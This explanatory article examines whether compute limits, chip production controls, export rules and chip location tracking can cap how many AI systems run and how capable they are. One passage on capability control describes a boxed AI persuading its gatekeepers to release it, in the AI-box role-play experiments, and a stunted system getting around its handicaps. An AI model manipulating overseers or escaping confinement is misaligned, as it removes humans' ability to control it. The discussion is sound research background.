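# Whether humans can limit the number and capabilities of AI systems by controlling their production and replication

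## What would it mean to limit the number and capabilities of AI systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that perform tasks people usually associate with intelligence, such as translating text, writing software or diagnosing disease. Today's leading systems learn most of their abilities from data rather than from rules written by programmers. Some researchers and governments want to limit such systems because people could misuse them. Others fear that humans could lose control of very capable systems.

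A limit can apply to the number of AI systems running at once, to their intelligence (the range and difficulty of the mental tasks they can complete), or to their physical capability (what they can move, build or break). A rule can restrict one of these without restricting the other two. For example, a weak chatbot could run as a million copies, and a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician may be unable to move physical objects.

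### Models, weights and instances

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error in the output, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. This takes weeks or months. The trained weights are stored in a file. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, the file is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

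The weights file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of one or more chips and runs inputs through the model. This computation is called inference, and each running copy of the model is called an instance. A company can start a thousand instances from one stored copy, or store a copy without running any. Stored copies matter because they determine who can start an instance.

Training and inference use the same kind of hardware in very different amounts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas a leading training run uses tens of thousands. Inference still takes the larger share of computing overall, because companies run their models for millions of users. Amazon's cloud business estimated around 2021 that inference made up 90% of its workload, and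 Google reported that it made up 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning. Both figures are too old to show today's proportions.

Compute is short for computing power. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of these steps in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, performs about 10^15 per second at the precision developers often use in training. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains that compute is both a stock and a flow, like litres of water and litres per second. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP every second for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in total, because a day has 86,400 seconds.

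The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One H100 chip would need more than 3,000 years to do that much computation. A cluster of 20,000 would need 58 days at full speed, and in practice several months, since chips in a training run work well below their rated maximum. Because half as many chips can reach the same total in twice the time, a cap on a cluster's speed only slows its owner down, while a cap on total FLOP restricts a training run however long it takes.

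### The four points of control

People can intervene when developers design and train a model, when someone copies it, when factories make the chips, and when an owner connects a system to machines.

| Point of control | What people restrict there | Number | Intelligence | Physical capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and training | Which models developers build, from what data and with how much compute | Indirectly: smaller models need fewer chips per instance | Yes | Indirectly |
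| Copying | Who obtains the weights | Partly: who can start instances | No | No |
| Chip production | How many AI chips exist and who has them | Yes: a ceiling on instances | Yes: a ceiling on training, and on computing time per task | Indirectly |
| Machines | Which robots, laboratories, vehicles and factories a system can operate | No | No | Yes |

Chip production affects both the number of AI systems and their intelligence, because the same chips can be used to train a better model, run more instances of an existing one, or let fewer instances compute for longer on each problem. Running more instances can also increase capability. Sastry and colleagues note that many copies of a language model working in parallel on one question do better than one copy alone, given some way of choosing the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) builds on this to criticize governments' compute thresholds,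 which so far apply only to training, even though capability is moving to the inference stage.

The biggest economic difference between AI and human skill is that AI can be copied. Every surgeon has to train for years, but an AI system has to learn a skill only once, as the Future of Humanity Institute paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* observes, and its owners can then copy the system as often as they like. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but training a model and running its copies both require scarce hardware.

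Controls on model weights and controls on chips therefore fail differently. If a government tries to limit a model's weights to a few trusted holders, a single theft is enough to make them impossible to recall, because everyone who obtains the file can share it and still keep a copy. If the government restricts chips and a smuggler gets a thousand of them through, the smuggler can use only those chips for training or inference, and must smuggle in another thousand to double that capacity.

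However, hardware only weakly limits how many copies the developer that trained the model can run. If each copy needs a few dozen chips, a 20,000-chip cluster could run several hundred copies on the day training ended. Hardware also only weakly limits small models, because anyone who downloads a model that fits on a household computer can run it without a data centre, and hundreds of millions of chips can run such models.

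### Why compute became the preferred lever

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a trained model) and skilled people. Anyone hoping to limit AI could in principle restrict any of these. Much of the policy literature focuses on compute, and Sastry and colleagues explain why most fully.

Part of their case is that a model's capabilities depend heavily on compute. The amount used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. Chips improved too, but the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or less than a hundredfold over the same period. Most of the rest came from developers spending far more on far larger clusters. They had good reason to, since researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task falls smoothly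 and predictably as compute, data and model size increase.

The other part is that compute is practicable to control, on account of four properties.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. They need construction permits and grid connections. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds a data centre would still need to find out what is running in it.

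Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging a cable. While one customer's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. Information is harder to restrict because people can copy it for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues call this difficulty the "copy problem", and it applies to data, algorithms and trained models.

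Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent, and civil liberties rightly restrict how far a government may control where researchers work and what they think about.

A handful of companies dominate the design of advanced AI chips, their manufacture, and the production of the machines that make them, so a government that wants to control the supply of chips has only a few companies to monitor.

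Some of these properties are more durable than others. Excludability and quantifiability come from chips being physical objects, so they should survive most changes in AI. Detectability lasts only as long as capable AI needs many chips in one place. Concentration describes the chip industry at present and could change, since export controls give the countries they target a strong reason to build their own industry.

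Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer study by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level after training on fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. The summary acknowledges that several of the study's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and calls suspicion about this healthy. Industry ties matter less for the physical facts in the argument, which are easy enough to check, than for the judgement about where controls should start, since the study recommends leaving small-scale computing alone.

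### Capability control and stunting

Proposals to restrict what an AI can do predate the interest in chips. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, separates physical restrictions from restrictions on information. Physical restrictions would deny the system manipulators and anything else it could use to start manufacturing. Restrictions on information might limit its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". According to the paper, such a system would still not be safe, because it could persuade its keepers to let it out. In five role-playing experiments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and persuaded the gatekeeper three times.

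In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such methods "capability control." John Danaher's account of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists four. Boxing cuts the system off from the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its interests. Tripwires shut a project down when tests reveal a forbidden action or an unexpected ability. Stunting means running the system on slow hardware, giving it less memory, or restricting the data it can process, and is the closest precursor to today's compute proposals.

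Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting an AI system, because too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software, while a system stunted too little may find a way around its handicaps. Restricting data is also difficult because nobody knows how much a very intelligent system could infer from a little. A system given only facts about peptide chemistry might work out a good deal about the world those facts came from.

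A national or global limit on compute resembles stunting on the scale of a whole industry, and it poses the same dilemma of finding a level that keeps AI useful but within bounds. Bostrom's methods mostly concern builders restraining their own systems, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* points out that a less careful developer can overtake a restrained system with an unrestrained one. Control over chips at least reaches that developer. The guide also says that capability control works much like slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but is not a solution in itself, and this applies to compute limits as well as to Bostrom's methods.

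Bostrom thought the better solution was motivation selection, which means giving a system the right goals. Researchers now usually call this alignment. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment and capability control need separate treatment. They define alignment as getting a model to follow human intentions and values, which depends on context; a request that is fine in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere. Capability control sets hard limits that hold in every context. For example, a model under such a limit would not give detailed instructions for making a human pathogen deadlier, whatever reason the user offered. They mean limits on a particular model's behaviour, which is narrower than limiting how many models run or how much hardware they get, but the distinction applies to those limits too.

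Limits on AI systems have one political advantage over values, which is that they are easier to agree on. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that groups that would never agree on what values an AI should have could still agree on what it means for an AI to stay confined and answer accurately. They could also agree on a count of chips. Even completely successful alignment would not settle how many AI systems there should be, because a million perfectly obedient instances would give a great deal of power to whoever gives them orders.

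## How many AI systems can the world's chips run?

Every running AI system takes up some of a chip's time and memory, so the world's stock of AI chips puts a ceiling on how many can run at once. A short formula gives a first estimate for language models, which write their output as a series of tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word:

instances at once = (chip speed × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per instance)

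The top line is the amount of arithmetic a chip does each second. Chip speed is the rated maximum in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the chip achieves. Chips fall short of the maximum because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The denominator is the number of arithmetic operations one instance needs each second. To produce a token, the chip multiplies each of the model's parameters, or weights, by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula counts only those, called the active parameters.

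For example, a chip with roughly the speed of an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^14 at 30% utilisation. A model with 50 billion active parameters requires 10^11 FLOP per token, so an instance writing 50 tokens a second requires 5 × 10^12 FLOP per second. The chip can therefore run about 60 instances.

Fifty tokens a second is roughly nine times as fast as most people read. If the chip's total output stayed the same, an operator could run 600 instances on it at five tokens a second, each still writing faster than a professional typist. A limit on the number of running systems therefore means little unless it also fixes how fast they run.

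### Why memory often runs out first

The formula counts only arithmetic, but a chip's speed is often limited by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory, because it has to read the model's weights for each new token. The technical notes *Memory-Bound Inference* use the example of LLaMA-2-7B, a small model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs about 4.2 milliseconds to read all 14 gigabytes, and a single user can get at most 238 tokens a second. At that rate the chip does arithmetic at about a third of one per cent of its top speed.

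Operators get around this by batching, which means the chip reads each weight once and applies it to many users' tokens. In the LLaMA example, about 300 users would have to share each reading before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

Memory size in turn limits batching. Each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer and which the chip also has to read for every token. In the illustration with 60 instances, 50 billion one-byte weights would fill 50 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving half a gigabyte per conversation. Bandwidth is a tighter limit, because reading the weights 50 times a second uses 2.5 of the chip's 3.35 terabytes per second, leaving enough to read less than 0.3 gigabytes of each conversation's cache per token.

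That may be enough for short chats, but it is too little for many AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks step by step using software tools. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that long agent conversations strain the chips' memory so much that operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage. The figure of 60 instances per chip is therefore too high for such work.

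Large models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Only some of them are active for any one token, but the memory has to hold them all because the next token may use different ones. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 20 H100s, not counting the additional memory needed for conversations.

This is why a running copy of a leading model is estimated to need a few dozen chips. Together, those chips hold one set of weights, which can serve hundreds or thousands of conversations. "Instance" can mean the loaded weights or a single conversation. The formula counts conversations, which are more like individual workers.

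Since memory matters so much, a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can serve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, notes that Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Nvidia racks running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Based on the specifications, the newer rack would do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar as the older one. In the best measured result it did 2.31 times as much, largely because the extra memory made room for a more efficient way of dividing up the work.

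No single conversion from chips to agents holds for every use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that how much memory agents need relative to arithmetic varies substantially with the task and the model's design. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, instead measures the number of agents directly. It replays real coding-agent sessions on a hardware system to find how many the system can sustain at an acceptable speed, and reports the result as agents per megawatt.

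### A training cluster becomes a workforce

The chips that trained a model can run it once training ends. We can calculate how many instances they can run from the amount of text the model was trained on, without knowing the model's size or the number of chips.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, against about 2 for inference, because training involves calculating how each weight should change as well as running the model. For example, a cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days processes 1.93 million tokens a second. Inference takes a third of the work per token, so at the same utilisation the cluster can afterwards process 5.79 million tokens a second, enough for about 116,000 instances at 50 tokens per second each. The number of instances doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model would have needed a proportionally faster cluster to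 finish training in 90 days.

The true number would probably be lower, because memory limits usually keep utilisation below what the same chips reach in training. Even at a third of the utilisation reached in training, the cluster could run almost 39,000 instances.

A limit on a training run's total FLOP does little to limit the number of AI instances a developer can run afterwards, because that number depends on the speed of the cluster. If the developer in the illustration used a cluster a quarter as fast and trained for 360 days, the total FLOP would be the same, but the cluster could run only 29,000 instances afterwards.

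Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) model the economic consequences in *Train Once, Deploy Many*. They assume that doubling the compute spent on inference doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. They also assume that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other, because a model with more training needs less inference compute for the same result. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c measures how much inference compute extra training saves. They put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

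If c is 1, an industry that doubles its chips can double both I and T and produce four times as much, and an industry with half the chips would produce a quarter as much. On this model, a cap on chips reduces output more than proportionally, but only if it comes before training. After training, the weights keep their quality, so a cut in chips reduces only the number of copies. The exchange typically holds over only a few factors of ten.

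A dangerous model is also harder to contain after training, because a finished model runs on so few chips. Governments would have to watch every cluster large enough to hold the model, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett therefore argues for stopping such models before anyone trains them.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, illustrates what a company can do with many copies. About 10,000 AI agents found a solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in September 2026 in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. If all of them ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person working full time about 440 years. At 60 agents per chip, this would have required fewer than 170 chips. The real number was probably much higher because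 long sessions need a lot of memory. Even at one chip per agent, the job would have occupied half of a 20,000-chip cluster for less than four days.

### The world's stock of chips

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined speed of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, not counting the servers and buildings around them. Chips are converted to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second with how many an H100 can. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

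The estimates are based on company reports, analysts' figures and news coverage, and for most individual chips the high estimate is about twice the low one. The estimates include chips that manufacturers have delivered but nobody has switched on yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's count of 20.2 million physical chips, most of which have a known owner.

The stock of AI chips is growing fast. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of the growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more units in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. Its third-quarter shipments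 came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

The capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents has grown faster than their arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index of this capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the capacity of all chips sold to date, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the difference, and Epoch expects growth to slow.

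A stock of 15 million H100s, each running 60 instances, could in principle support 900 million AI systems. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes a more careful estimate for chips produced from 2025 through 2027. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, whose supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, and multiplies the resulting number of chips by the number of agents each can run.

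With today's most capable models, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents at once. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion. The choice of model changes the number by a factor of 11 to 57, about as much as chip sales would grow in two and a half to four and a half years at the recent rate.

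These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Companies also use chips for training and research, new data centres may open late, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Hours are also a crude measure of work, because agents often work faster than people and the quality of their work varies. However, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, a cap on chips would limit AI use almost at once.

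### Would a cap on chips cap the number of systems?

At any given moment, the world's chips can run only a limited number of instances of a given model at a given speed, and making more copies of the weights does not raise that limit. Over several years, the same chips can support more instances of equal capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

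Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some of that fall may come from sellers accepting lower profits or from chips becoming cheaper, neither of which lets an existing chip do more work. The number of equally capable systems that a fixed stock of chips could run may therefore grow by less than 13-fold a year.

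Hardware appears to contribute fairly little to the fall in price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. That is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year, which would leave roughly a ninefold yearly fall for everything else. It is hard to say how much of this comes from using less computing and how much from thinner profit margins.

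Some of the saving is certainly real. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Both methods use more compute in training and reduce the compute needed for each answer afterwards. A freeze on chip production would not stop either method. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, training compute is a running total that grows as long as some chips are used for training, so output per chip would keep rising during a freeze.

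A cautious assumption is that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. A frozen stock of chips could then run nine times as many equally capable instances after two years. Without the freeze, if agent capacity also kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the increase would be about 190-fold. A freeze would therefore prevent most of the growth, but the number of instances would still rise steeply.

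This applies to systems of a fixed ability. The number of instances of the newest model may not rise if each generation uses more computing than the last. Owners can also use the computing they save to let each instance reason for longer, which raises capability instead of the number of instances.

The effect of a cap also depends on its unit. If a government capped total arithmetic speed but let owners replace old chips, they could choose replacements with more memory and faster connections. In the year to mid-2026, agent capacity per unit of arithmetic speed rose by a factor of about 1.8, and a cap on H100-equivalents would not have limited any of that increase.

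A complete halt to chip production would be stricter, because chips wear out, generally after several years, though estimates differ. If a fifth of them failed each year while efficiency tripled, the remainder could still run 2.4 times as many equally capable instances as the year before. To keep that number level, a government would have to ensure that two-thirds of the chips went out of use every year.

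## Can governments control who makes and buys AI chips?

To hold the world's stock of AI chips at a chosen level, governments would have to know how many are made and where they go. Production is easier to watch because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through the same few companies. Tracking chips to their users is much harder, as the United States has found since 2022, when it began trying to keep them out of China. That effort is the main real-world test of chip control so far.

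### How factories make an AI chip

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or contract chipmaker. TSMC uses light to print the circuits onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds machines that can print with it. TSMC then cuts the discs into rectangular pieces called logic dies, which do the chip's arithmetic.

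The logic dies need fast memory beside them. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a slab of silicon that connects them with thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory. Koopmanschap and Barten find that no other company does this packaging at a comparable scale.

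Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. These steps are therefore good places to control the total number of chips made. Inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants could count most frontier chips before they ship.

No single government has authority over all these companies. The United States reaches the foreign ones through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

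Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Its builder would also need lithography machines from a single supplier, which knows its customers. A secret factory would become easier to build if developers learned to reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, because it could then be smaller and make fewer or simpler chips. Even so, the factory would be easier to find than the data centre using its chips, so hidden data centres would probably become a problem first.

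A country that rejects a limit does not need to hide its factories. China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes AI chips openly, using older machines.

Most buyers are as easy to identify as the manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other buyers are harder to identify. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

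### What the United States restricted and relaxed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. A year later it revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and extended the ban on chip sales to cover Chinese-headquartered companies operating in other countries.

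In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks in preparation. In January 2025, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for foundries and packaging companies to make on their customers. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C, the leading 2025 chip of the Chinese company Huawei, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which shows why these companies had good reason to check their customers.

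In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on certain chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review these sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The rule limits a chip's shipments to China to half the number shipped to American users, and it requires buyers to screen remote users. Because the limit depends on American demand for the same chip, it doesn't fix how much computing China may acquire.

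In a hypothetical scenario where the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 has the arithmetic speed of an H100, so three million of them would equal more than three times Huawei's expected production for the year.

On 16 November 2026, BIS tightened the rules again. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centres, foundries and exporters must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

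The rule also closes two legal gaps, as McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). It bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are forbidden to buy, and it restores restrictions on Chinese shell companies ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. Officials had not fully enforced those restrictions. McGuire also identifies a gap inside the United States, where licensing rules for exporters do not stop Chinese firms from buying AI chips.

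### How many chips reached China anyway

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites. That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, and is about 2% of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes give a minimum count. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling.

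The estimate of 450,000 chips depends heavily on what share were in unknown schemes, which Feldgoise says could be 50% or 90%. If the known schemes involved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%. The estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He did not make clear how many. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and McGuire describes the answers as evasive.

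Megaspeed shows how a buyer can satisfy the rules on paper. In November 2023, three weeks after Commerce barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, Megaspeed's owner transferred it to a new Singaporean company. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and bought AI chips worth billions. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was officially Singaporean. Investigators have not yet established how many of the chips, if any, went on to China, or what Nvidia knew.

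Jensen Huang said in a written statement (Huang, 2026) that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has an interest in both claims, but reported events partly support the second. According to reports, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

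Remote access may be a bigger gap in chip controls than smuggling. A Chinese developer can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet without moving any chips across a border. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, mentions reports of such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

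The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule, which came three weeks after the forecast, should reduce that figure if cloud companies can find out who their customers really are. A developer might also try to avoid the rule by splitting its work among several providers, because the rule covers only large quantities.

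### Can a chip prove where it is?

Export officials use trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to foreign buyers to look for smuggled chips. Location verification would give them another source of leads by checking whether exported chips are still where they should be.

The best-known method uses timing. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the time taken gives a limit on the distance:

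greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away along the cable, so it can't be in China. Its owner can delay the response but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick response is good evidence that the chip is nearby.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. A chip that doesn't reply could be in a smuggler's warehouse, or its owner could have switched it off. A smuggler who copied the secret key could have another device answer from the approved location. Even a perfect system would locate only the chip, and would not reveal that somebody in another country was renting it.

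CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* compared timing with physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other ways of locating chips, such as satellite positioning. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, varying the costs and the amount of smuggling. In every scenario, timing found at least as many missing chips per dollar as physical inspections.

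The CSET researchers do not expect timing to stop smuggling. It could help investigators decide where to look and make smugglers spend money to evade it, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling that would deter. Because timing has serious limitations, the researchers recommend adding physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

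In March 2026, a House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Commerce could choose a mechanism based on timing, but it could also settle for periodic audits. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), which disclaims any legal expertise, points out that these audits could be announced in advance. A chip owner could then hide evidence before the inspectors arrived.

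The Chip Security Act was close to passing on 9 December 2026 but was not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill the day before. The bill includes the act and two other bills on chip exports, and both chambers still had to vote on it, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). McGuire explains that the AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would block exports to China of ASML's most advanced machines other than its EUV machines.

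### Has China replaced the chips it cannot buy?

A common objection to export controls is that they help the industry they are meant to hold back. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and experience.

Chinese developers are running more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the faults they find to help Huawei improve its software. Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will probably produce 1.5 million in 2026. Chinese demand is so strong that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

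Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. More demand cannot raise its output much until the company gets more memory and better factories, and export controls restrict both. Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, most of them much faster than Huawei's. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output will be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the figure is only 6%.

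Much of Huawei's 2026 production also depends on foreign memory or on a slower substitute for HBM:

| Memory source | Estimated Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

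Logic dies are another problem for Huawei. Its supplier, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

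Software adds to the gap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

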